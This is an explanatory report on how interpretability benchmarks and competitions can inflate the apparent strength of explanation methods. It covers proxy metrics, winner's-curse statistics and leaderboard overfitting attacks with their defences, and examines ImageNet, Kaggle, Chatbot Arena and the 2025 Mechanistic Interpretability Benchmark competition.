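# Overclaiming in interpretability research: how benchmark competitions can inflate the apparent strength of explanation methods

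## What interpretability benchmarks score and what overclaiming means

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network until its outputs are good. Engineers do not write the rules the network follows, and nobody can simply read them off the numbers. An interpretability method takes a trained network and produces an explanation of its behaviour or internal parts.

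Many explanation methods exist, and they often disagree. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, in which they run several methods on the same data, score them by the same metric and rank them, sometimes in an open competition. A high rank is some evidence about a method, but it is easy to conclude too much from it. Overclaiming means stating a stronger or broader conclusion about a method than the evidence supports, whether intentionally or not.

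### What the methods produce

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to the network's output. Suppose a network classifies the film review "The plot dragged but the acting was superb" as positive. A high score on "superb" implies that the classification depended on that word. Researchers can test this by deleting words in order, starting with the highest score, and measuring how fast the network's confidence falls.

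A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that supposedly carries out a given task. A common example, also used in *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". Researchers usually test a circuit with activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input, such as a sentence with other names. If patching everything outside the circuit leaves the model's preference for "Mary" almost intact, the circuit contains most of what matters for the task.

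A featurizer maps a single internal vector, a list of numbers the network computes, to new coordinates meant to match human concepts, and back. For example, when a model adds 17 and 25, one of the new coordinates might seem to hold the carried 1. To test this, a researcher can run the model on 30 + 47, where nothing carries, and copy that coordinate's value into the run on 17 + 25. If the coordinate does hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

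### Why the score is a proxy

All of these tests aim at faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Each benchmark measures it by its own formula. For circuits, Mueller and colleagues use

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{network}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where *m* is the difference between the model's scores for two competing answers, and "empty" is the network with every component patched. If the difference is 4 in the full network, 0 in the empty one and 3 when only the circuit keeps its own values, then *f* is 0.75.

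This formula doesn't compare the reported circuit with the correct one, because nobody knows the correct circuit for an ordinary trained network. If it were known, Mueller and colleagues point out, one could compute precision (the share of reported connections that are real) and recall (the share of real connections that the method reported). They trained one model to implement a known circuit, and for that model they score a method by how reliably it ranks the circuit's real connections above all others. For the other models, they have to use behaviour under patching as a proxy for correctness.

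Researchers also disagree on which stand-in to use. Some use "faithfulness" to mean that a circuit helps the model do the task well, and others to mean that it reproduces everything the model does on the task, including its mistakes. A component that pushes the model towards the wrong answer belongs in the circuit only under the second definition. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) finds that papers on text descriptions of single neurons also often use different scoring functions without theoretical justification.

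There may also be no single correct explanation to score against. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the defensible choices in a circuit analysis of one model on one task, and found that the conclusions differed in 73% of pairs of analyses. The most common conclusion, reached in 41% of analyses, placed the behaviour in a widely distributed set of components in the early layers. The second most common, reached in 28%, placed it in a sparse set in the late layers.

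### The alternative to benchmarks

Ranking explanation methods on shared tests, even if premature, is better than the usual practice without them. The best evidence comes from genomics, where biologists use interpretability methods to study which stretches of DNA a predictive model relies on. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in the position paper *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, collected 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 and had a language model extract how each one used and checked its explanations. (One author checked a random 100 by hand and agreed with 98% of the extractions.) Of the papers collected, 86% used a single interpretability method. In nearly half, researchers relied on looking at the output and judging whether it made sense, while in 2.81% they ran laboratory experiments. Most papers reported one to three successes, typically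 without disclosing how many other cases the researchers had examined.

Zhou and colleagues then checked what this practice could miss. They fine-tuned three genomic models to predict where each of five transcription factors binds. These proteins attach to DNA at short patterns called motifs. They ran five attribution methods on the models and compared the results with experimentally supported motif positions for over 88,000 sequences.

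The methods disagreed with each other. Rank correlations between their importance scores, averaged over models and proteins, never exceeded 0.373, and one pair's was slightly negative. On the 20 most important positions, the closest pair reached a Jaccard similarity of 0.494, and most pairs scored lower. The paper describes 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, which slightly understates the overlap. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared positions by the number that appear on either list, so two lists of 20 with that score share about 13.

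Success also depended heavily on the protein. For one of the three models, the authors scored the overlap between the highest-attribution region and the known motif from 0 to 1. For CTCF, which has a long and clear motif, every method had a median above 0.5. For MAX, which the authors had also picked as an easy case, medians were between 0.2 and 0.4, and for SP1 and TBP almost all sequences scored near zero. It would still have been easy to find a few good-looking examples for a figure.

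Low overlap with a motif database does not by itself show that the attribution methods failed. The database records where a protein binds, not what the model uses to predict binding. If the model predicts SP1 binding from the general composition of the surrounding DNA, as the authors suspect, an attribution that ignores the motif might describe the model correctly. The masking test is more direct evidence against the methods. When the authors masked the supposedly important positions, the model's confidence for SP1 and TBP hardly changed, whichever method had chosen them.

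Explanation research more widely has a similar problem. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to classify 617 papers from three large machine learning conferences. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method, 56% as claiming to test faithfulness and 11% as including a user study. These figures are rough, since the manual check covered only 25 answers and agreed with 88% of them. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that people elsewhere in machine learning could tell which ad hoc ideas worked by measuring gains in prediction, but that explanation research lacks any such signal.

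Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark for much the same reason. Researchers tended to compare their new methods with older ones through ad hoc evaluations, on metrics that might not generalise, so there was no good way to tell whether a new method was a real advance. The record of benchmarks in the rest of machine learning gives some grounds for hope. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) argues that anyone who accepts that progress in AI is real must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. He also lists the standing complaints against them, including Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure degrades once people compete on it.

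### Data splits and leaderboards

The standard defence against self-deception is to score a method on data that wasn't used to build it. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark divides its data into four parts. Participants search for circuits or features on the training set and tune their settings on the validation set. They can download the public test set and score themselves on it as often as they like, so they can experiment quickly. The organisers withhold the private test set, so participants upload their circuits or featurizers and see at most a score.

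For the Mary-and-John task, the private test set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data. This makes the test harder, but it also makes a drop in score ambiguous. The participant may have tuned too closely to the public examples, or the method may work poorly on unfamiliar words.

A test set can become less reliable with repeated use even if its examples stay hidden, because each score reveals a little information about them. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied contests on Kaggle, a platform for prediction competitions, where participants repeatedly scored their entries on hidden examples and a public ranking showed the results. To guard against this problem, the organisers based the final ranking on a separate test set that they used only once.

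Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe a benchmark as having four components, which are the problem, the split data, the metric and the public leaderboard. The leaderboard affects how people should read a score, because it ranks entries from many teams, some of which enter many times, by a single number and draws attention to the highest. If twenty equally good methods enter, chance determines which one wins, and the winning score will on average overstate how good that method is. The reward for coming first can also be large because, as Freiesleben and Zezulka observe, researchers justify new algorithms largely by beating the previous best on a benchmark.

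### Three gaps between score and claim

A benchmark result can fall short of the claim that someone builds on it in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

A claim based on a benchmark score can be too strong in three ways. The first is adaptive overfitting, where the score drops on fresh data of the same kind because part of the gain came from choosing or adjusting the method by its earlier scores on the same test set. The second, which this report calls the proxy gap, occurs when the score is stable but the metric does not measure whether the explanation is correct. The third is the scope gap, where the explanation is correct for the models and tasks in the benchmark but the claim covers far more than those. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the terms internal, content and external validity, borrowed from the theory of psychological testing, for roughly the conditions that fail in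 these three cases.

A paper can claim more than its benchmark score supports. For example, a hypothetical team might top a circuit leaderboard on the Mary-and-John task with a faithfulness of 0.95, against 0.90 for the runner-up, and write, "Our method finds the mechanism."

Suppose the team had scored 300 variants on the public test set and submitted the best one, which then scored 0.89 on newly generated sentences while the runner-up stayed at 0.90. The claim would fail because the team had overfit to the public test set, and one clean private test set would have revealed this.

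Now suppose the 0.95 holds on every fresh batch, but the team's rivals find a circuit with hardly any connections in common that also scores 0.95. Each circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, so neither team can call its own "the" mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of case in the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Patching can show that a set of components is enough to shift the output, but not that the set is necessary or unique. More test data would not help, because both circuits get the same score. The proxy gap can be much wider. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), attributions, sparse autoencoders (a popular kind of featurizer) and even causal analyses can yield plausible-looking explanations of networks with random, untrained weights.

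Finally, even if the circuit is correct and unique, the team has shown this only in GPT-2 Small, an old model with 117 million parameters, on sentences of one pattern. "Our method finds the mechanism" doesn't state these limits, so a reader will take it to cover current language models and other tasks. Mueller and colleagues caution that GPT-2 Small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms than larger models. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues point out that a method that picks out the right pixels in a photograph may still miss a short motif in a long DNA sequence. The team can close this gap by testing the method on new models and tasks, or by narrowing the claim in the abstract.

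Wording of this kind is common. Joshi and colleagues took 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the strength of the language with what the method could establish, on a scale from correlation to the effect of an intervention to what would have happened in a particular case. They found that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, typically because a paper described the results of a patching experiment as "the circuit" or as what a component "encodes". If stock phrases are not counted as overclaims, the share drops to 47%. A language model did the initial coding under human oversight, and hedged claims counted at full strength, so the figure measures how a quick reader might misread a paper. Joshi and colleagues explicitly ask that nobody cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

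## How reusing a test set inflates scores: ImageNet, Kaggle and Chatbot Arena

Luck helps decide who comes first on a benchmark, so the winner's score tends to be too high even if the metric is perfect and nobody cheats. Participants can inflate their scores much more by using them to design the next entry.

The practical effect is less clear. Researchers who looked for this problem on heavily used machine learning benchmarks found surprisingly little of it. But most of those benchmarks had large test sets, while some interpretability test sets contain only 50 items.

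### The luck of the winner

Suppose a method gets each test item right with probability *p*. Its score on *n* items then varies around *p* with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a method that is right 80% of the time, this comes to 5.7 percentage points on 50 items and 1.3 points on 1,000.

Now suppose 20 equally good methods enter, and their errors are independent. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner should score about 10.6 points too high on 50 items and 2.4 points too high on 1,000. The bell curve is slightly inaccurate for 50 items, and an exact calculation gives 9.9 points. On the small test, the winner would therefore score about 90%, even though it is right 80% of the time.

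This calculation is the same whether the entries come from one team or from 20. A single team that picks the best of its own 20 variants is doing the simplest kind of adaptive overfitting. If 20 teams enter once each, nobody has adapted anything, but the top score is still too high. Keeping the test set private doesn't help, as Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOTA or Luck?*, because the error comes from the limited number of items. To get an unbiased score, the organisers have to test the winner again on new items.

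Real entries gain less than this, because they tend to fail on the same hard items. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, each score's error has a part that all entries share and a part of its own. The shared part shifts all scores equally, so picking the highest score inflates it only through the entry's own part, whose standard deviation is √(1−ρ) times the full standard error. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected inflation falls to about a third, or 3.3 points on 50 items and 0.7 on 1,000.

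The correlation is hard to estimate. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured it for several fine-tuned versions of one language model. It was 0.90 when they pooled all test questions, but 0.46 for the score that a leaderboard would rank by. That score averaged two benchmarks equally, and the smaller one, on which the versions differed more, accounted for about 91% of the noise. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they treated whole school subjects in the larger benchmark, instead of single questions, as the random units. They calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on the correlation.

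Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation on real leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had scores on 500 programming tasks and two tied for the lead at 79.2%. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries on each sample, and measured how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on the full set. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated the inflation at 0.9 points. They placed 13 entries in the leading group, and 13 equally good, independent entries would produce inflation of about 3 points.

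An inflation of 0.9 points is small, but it is about the size of the gains that people report as progress. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues also checked their method by ranking entries on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

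*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) also shows the effect of test size. It examines language-model systems that try out changes to themselves and keep those that appear to score better. Among 72 changes accepted in the first round, the observed score overstated the improvement by an average of 9.1 points with 16 test items, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256.

### Learning the answers from the scores

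A participant who gets a score back after every submission can do far better than just picking their best submission. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how, using a "boosting attack" that requires no knowledge of the subject. A slightly strengthened version works as follows.

A participant submits 100 lists of random answers to a test with 1,000 yes/no items whose answers are hidden. Each list scores about 50%, give or take 1.6 points. The participant then flips every answer in each list that scores below 50%, so a 49% list becomes a 51% list. After flipping, the average list scores about 51.3%.

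The participant then takes a majority vote of the 100 lists on each item. On average, about 51.3 of the 100 votes are correct, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority vote scores about 60% on the leaderboard. It would score 50% on fresh items, because the participant has learned only some of this test's answers.

Choosing the best of the 100 random lists would have given about 54%. With 400 lists, the best one still scores less than 55%, while the vote reaches about 69%. In general, the attacker's gain grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions.

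(In the version that Blum and Hardt printed, the participant discards the low-scoring lists instead of flipping them. That gives about 57% in this example, and the gain grows at the same rate.)

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated competition with 12,000 items, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker didn't need to know which items these were. Under Kaggle's scoring rule at the time, which reported scores to five decimal places, the final submission scored much better than chance on the leaderboard but remained at chance on the other 8,000 items.

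The attack shows that accurate scores alone can leak a leaderboard's hidden answers. Few real participants would submit random answers, but a team that keeps and combines every small change that raised its score is doing something similar, though milder, and may have no bad intent.

### Giving participants less information

Competition organisers usually respond by limiting how often people can submit and by rounding the scores. Blum and Hardt proposed a rule with a mathematical guarantee, which they called the Ladder. It works with the loss, which for a yes/no test is the share of wrong answers, and with a step size η that the organiser chooses:

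1. The organiser computes the loss of the new submission on the hidden items.
2. If it is lower than the best loss reported so far by more than η, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and reports it as the new best.
3. Otherwise the organiser reports the old best again.

If η is one percentage point and the participant's best reported accuracy is 70%, submissions that get 55% and 70.6% right both produce the reply "70%". A submission that gets 71.4% right produces "71%". The random lists in the attack hardly ever improve on the previous best, so the participant almost never learns which way to flip them.

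The guarantee concerns the gap between the best loss on the leaderboard and the lowest true loss among all submissions so far. With a suitable step size, the largest gap over the whole competition is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions *k* appears only inside a logarithm because a loss between 0 and 1 can improve by a full step of size η at most about 1/η times. All other replies repeat the old number, so the number of possible feedback histories is limited, and a standard statistical bound can cover every entry a participant might submit in response to any of them. A smaller step makes the reported scores more precise but allows more histories, and balancing these two effects gives the cube root.

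The guarantee is weak for small tests. Without constant factors, the expression is about 0.23 for 100 submissions on 1,000 items and about 0.05 for the same number on 100,000 items. Blum and Hardt also proved that no scoring rule can guarantee an error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*), even if participants choose all their submissions in advance.

In experiments, the Ladder did better than this worst case. Blum and Hardt used a version that sets the step size automatically, by requiring a new entry to beat the old one by more than the noise in the difference between them. Against this version, an adapted form of their attack gained no more than expected from picking the best of the random lists. When they used the Ladder to recompute the leaderboard of a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, the ranking barely changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so this result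 shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an honest contest.

The Ladder's other weakness is that a participant can open several accounts and collect separate feedback on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a guarantee for this case, and the number of test items it requires for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) describes a related method, the reusable holdout. The analyst may ask for any average over the data, such as a model's accuracy, and an algorithm called Thresholdout compares its value on the training set with its value on the held-out set. If the two roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the held-out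 value with some random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

The noise keeps any single held-out example from having much influence on the replies, so the analyst can't tailor a model to individual examples. Only questions that expose overfitting count toward the limit, so analysts who rarely overfit can ask many questions. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), this limit grows with the square of the number of held-out examples.

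### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the most prominent benchmark in image recognition. Its annual challenge kept the test labels on a server and allowed each team two submissions a week, a limit that the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also uses.

In June 2015, the ImageNet organisers (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015. The limit for that period was about 47. More than 40 of the team's submissions fell within five days in March. The organisers said the team's results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked the team to stay out of the challenge for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised to the organisers for what he called a mistake. After Baidu dismissed him,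 he told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was baseless.

The organisers said the extra submissions could have helped the team in two ways. The team could pick the best of many very similar solutions, gaining "a small but potentially significant advantage", and it could use the test data to decide what to work on next.

The first advantage must have been small. The test set had 100,000 images, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*. If 200 independent entries each have a true accuracy of 95%, the best will score about 0.2 percentage points too high on a test of that size, and entries that resemble one another would gain less. The second advantage is harder to estimate, because nobody outside the team knows how it used the scores. Nobody has shown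 how much of the reported result was inflation, if any.

### New photographs for an old benchmark

Most ImageNet researchers developed and compared their models on the validation set and never used the test server. The validation labels were public, so researchers could score themselves as often as they liked. After almost ten years of this, one would expect a lot of adaptive overfitting.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 images by repeating the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny images, then ran existing models on both new test sets.

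The scores fell by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed. The top ImageNet model came third on the new images, and most others moved by a few places at most.

A drop like this could mean that models have adapted to the old images, that the new images are harder, or that the new sample is unlucky. With 10,000 images, chance could account for only about one point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared earlier models with later ones. Later models dropped less than earlier ones. Adaptive overfitting should have had the opposite effect, because researchers had developed the later models after many more rounds of scoring on the same images. Each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the figure was about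 1.7.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly when they used only the easiest images from their pool. The argument assumes that later models had adapted more. If every model had overfitted by the same amount, the comparison would not show it. But a constant overstatement would leave the ranking intact, and most people use a leaderboard for its ranking.

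### The Kaggle competitions

Kaggle is a cleaner test because it usually splits the hidden items at random between the public leaderboard and the private final ranking. The two parts should be equally hard, so if a submission scores higher on the public part by more than chance would explain, adaptive overfitting is the likely cause. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

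They looked most closely at the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In all but one, private scores rose along with public ones, with no sign that participants were improving only on the public items. The organisers of the remaining competition confirmed that its split had not been properly random. Among the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to adapt, the gaps between public and private scores were somewhat larger but usually still small. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, for example, the leading public scores were about one point higher than the private ones.

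There may still have been some overfitting. In most of the four largest accuracy competitions, gaps between public and private scores were larger than a simple chance model predicts, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues caution that the chance model treats the submissions as unrelated, although many participants used the same standard software. Also, with hundreds of thousands of test items, even a tiny gap would stand out from chance.

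The competitions with large gaps are the most relevant to interpretability. One had a public test set of 90 items. Another had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from seven people, which the organisers had split by person. Recordings from the same person resemble each other, so the test's effective size is much smaller than the number of recordings. Two more of these competitions had fewer than 600 test items in total.

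Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on test-set reuse make machine learning more reliable. They can't answer this with their data, because Kaggle already limited how often people could submit. The study shows only that overfitting was rare under such limits.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), written by people who run competitions, reports that they had been "deeply surprised" to learn how little harm the reuse of test sets had done. One plausible reason, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people who only check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Another, proposed in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that similar models make similar mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the best one inflates its score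 less.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that test-set overfitting is also harder when there are many classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so a random guess is almost always wrong and its score reveals very little about the right answers. The same paper examined automated searches that repeatedly score a model's settings on the same data. It found no overfitting of the choice of settings in about 60% of the searches, but did find it in the rest.

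### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

ImageNet and Kaggle at least had rules about who could submit and how often. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, raised the question of what happens when companies can test many versions of a model and publish only one. Visitors type in a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from game results.

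*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had been testing several unreleased models at once on Chatbot Arena, with no obligation to publish the scores. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models also compete on the site.

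"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates the advantage of testing several variants of a model, using a simulation and an experiment. The paper reports the simulation inconsistently. Its summary says that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20 variants. In the experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies received 1,052 and 1,069 points, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which received 1,059 and 1,097 points.

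Arena, the organisation that runs the site, disputed much of this. It said the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and was not based on Arena's actual data. By its own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and the gain shrinks as new votes come in. It said the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores did not really differ. It also said that any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

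Arena's estimate of the size of the effect is more believable. With 3,000 votes, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 rating points on a chess-style scale. The top score among 50 equally good variants would be about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 rating points. This rough calculation ignores ties and assumes independence, but its result is much closer to Arena's 11 than to 100. The simulation also lets the variants differ in true quality, so part of its gain comes from finding a better model, which is a legitimate use of testing.

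The reply about identical copies doesn't answer the criticism, though. Singh and colleagues chose identical copies because any difference between their scores had to be noise. A company that publishes the higher score benefits from that noise, even if the intervals overlap. The software developer Simon Willison made a similar criticism of Arena's first public response, which stressed that the site publishes a score only for the model that a company releases. He said this fails to address companies testing dozens of models and publishing only the best one.

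Singh and colleagues want every score published permanently, including those of private variants, and a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Arena said that if more than 10 models had been in testing at once, it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after release. Fresh votes are a sound remedy because nobody used them to select the model, but they reduce the inflation slowly if the old votes stay in the average. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point inflation only to about 7 points.

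### When the inflation is large

The size of the test set matters most, but how participants use the scores can matter nearly as much. The table below gives the expected gap between leaderboard score and true accuracy, in percentage points, for three test sizes, based on the calculations earlier in this section.

| Source of the inflation | 50 items | 1,000 items | 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
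| Best of 20 independent entries, each 80% accurate | 10.6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Best of 20 such entries with correlation 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Majority-vote attack with 100 submissions, true accuracy 50% | 37 | 10 | 1 |

Even a deliberate attack gains only about a point on a test set of 100,000 items. This is partly why the Baidu affair probably distorted the scores less than the number of submissions suggests. With only 50 items, an honest contest among 20 similar methods can produce a lead of several points by luck alone. Adaptive feedback then makes the inflation much worse, unless the organisers restrict it or participants use it sparingly.

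Readers can't correct for any of this when a team reports only its best variant, because they have to guess how many variants it tried and how similar they were. If the team discloses that it tried 27, readers can discount the best score accordingly. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacently ranked models on another language-model leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to distinguish from chance even if the higher-ranked team had tested just one model. The third-ranked model's lead was large enough, but Yang and Chen calculated that it would no longer be sufficient evidence if the developers had privately tried three or more variants.

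## The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark and its 2025 competition

Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in spring 2025, and that summer BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran a competition on it. Participants submit circuits to the benchmark's circuit track and featurizers to its causal-variable track. The organisers took reasonable precautions against overusing test sets, but the winning scores are hard to interpret, partly because of how the metrics work and partly because some of the published comparisons mix scores from different data.

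### Tasks and models

The benchmark uses four short tasks with clear answers. The first is the Mary-and-John task, which researchers call indirect object identification, and the second is two-digit arithmetic. The third asks multiple-choice questions that need no outside knowledge. For example, the prompt might state that a box is brown, ask for its colour and list four lettered options. The fourth uses school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which has an Easy set and a Challenge set. Mueller and colleagues chose the first two tasks because researchers had already studied them extensively, and the other two because they hadn't.

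The causal-variable track also uses RAVEL, which tests whether a method can isolate one fact about a city from the others. If a researcher changes the model's internal record of the country Paris is in, the model's answer about the country should change, but its answer about the language spoken in Paris should still be French.

The benchmark uses GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The circuit track adds the model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. The small models are left out of the harder tasks because they can't do them. All of these models are far smaller than the leading chatbots of 2026, so even a perfect result would not show that a method works on models of that size.

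### How the circuit track turns circuits into scores

Most circuit methods score the importance of every connection, or edge, in the network. To get a circuit of a given size, researchers keep the highest-scoring edges and patch the rest. Under the competition's rules (BlackboxNLP, *Shared Task*, 2025), participants submit either these importance scores or nine finished circuits, which may contain at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the edges, respectively.

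The organisers then compute the faithfulness *f* of the circuit at each size. A circuit with *f* = 0 does no better than a network with everything patched, and a circuit with *f* = 1 prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full network does. Two integrals combine these values into scores for the method as a whole:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

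Here *C<sub>k</sub>* is the circuit that contains a proportion *k* of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well the circuits do the task, and higher is better. The circuit-model difference (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues introduced separate metrics because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both properties.

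CPR has no upper limit, because a circuit can outperform the model it came from. Suppose the full network scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" and the fully patched network scores them equally. If some edges in the network push towards "John", a method can leave them out. The remaining circuit might then score "Mary" 10 points above "John", which gives *f* = 2.5.

This circuit does the task very well but describes the model poorly. The model's preference for "Mary" is 4 points, while the circuit's is 10 because it omits the edges that hold the preference down. CPR gives full credit for the excess, while CMD counts it as an error of 1.5 at that circuit size. A team that tops the CPR ranking has therefore shown that it can find the parts of the network that help most with the task, but another team may have described the model better.

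One entry's two scores can also refer to different circuits. On GPT-2 Small, the competition's leading ensemble had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. No single set of circuits can have both, because if *f* averages 2.43 over all sizes, its average distance from 1 must be at least 1.43. The organisers must have built two sets of circuits from the same importance scores. An edge's importance score is positive if the edge helps and negative if it hurts, so presumably the CPR circuits keep the most helpful edges and the CMD circuits keep those with the largest effect in either direction. Readers who see both numbers in the same row could easily think that one circuit both outperforms the model and matches it closely.

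Both integrals also give most of their weight to large circuits, although a circuit is useful as an explanation mainly when it is small. Circuits with more than 10% of the edges account for nine tenths of the range of *k*, while circuits with up to 1% account for one hundredth. If we join the points with straight lines, a method whose circuits have *f* = 0 at every size up to 1%, *f* = 0.5 at 2% and *f* = 1 from 5% upwards has a CMD of 0.025. That is about as good as the leading scores in the competition, even though the method's 1% circuit is useless.

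CPR has a similar quirk at the bottom of its scale. A method whose circuits have *f* = 0 at every size up to 50% would still score about 0.25, because the circuit with all the edges is the network itself, which has *f* = 1 by definition.

Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the best and worst possible faithfulness are unclear, so they included the model with the known circuit. For the other models, the main evidence that the scores are meaningful is that they produce sensible rankings. For example, methods that average gradients over several intermediate inputs beat the simpler methods they were meant to improve on, and circuits made of edges beat circuits made of whole components. Mueller and colleagues say these results increase their confidence that the field has made real progress.

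### Limits on submissions and small test sets

The leaderboard uses the private test set, in which the Mary-and-John examples have new sentence templates as well as new names. BlackboxNLP allowed two submissions per week, not counting those with formatting errors. The call for submissions came out on 14 May 2025 and results were due on 1 August, so a participant could have made up to about 22 scored submissions.

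This limit is strict compared with the 200 or more submissions the Baidu team made to ImageNet. It makes the boosting attack impractical, since a team can learn little about the hidden data from 22 scores. The winner can still benefit from luck, by an amount that depends on the number of items.

The benchmark is weakest in its private multiple-choice set, which has only 50 items. If a featurizer passes the test on 95% of them, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so another at 97% may not be any better. For RAVEL, Mueller and colleagues list one test set instead of a public and a private one, so nobody can check whether a method does worse on hidden examples.

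### Who entered and what won

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two non-linear featurizers in the causal-variable track. With so few entries, the winning scores were less likely to be inflated by luck than they would be on a busy leaderboard, but the competition also covered only a small part of current research.

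One of the three circuit teams included Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who also wrote the findings paper as organisers. Such overlap is common in small research communities, and nothing indicates that the team used private data, but a private test set offers less protection when organisers compete.

Combining several methods and discarding edges whose contribution was unstable both worked well in the circuit track. Arad and colleagues saw no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. They also didn't compare running times, so a method could have come out ahead by using more computing power.

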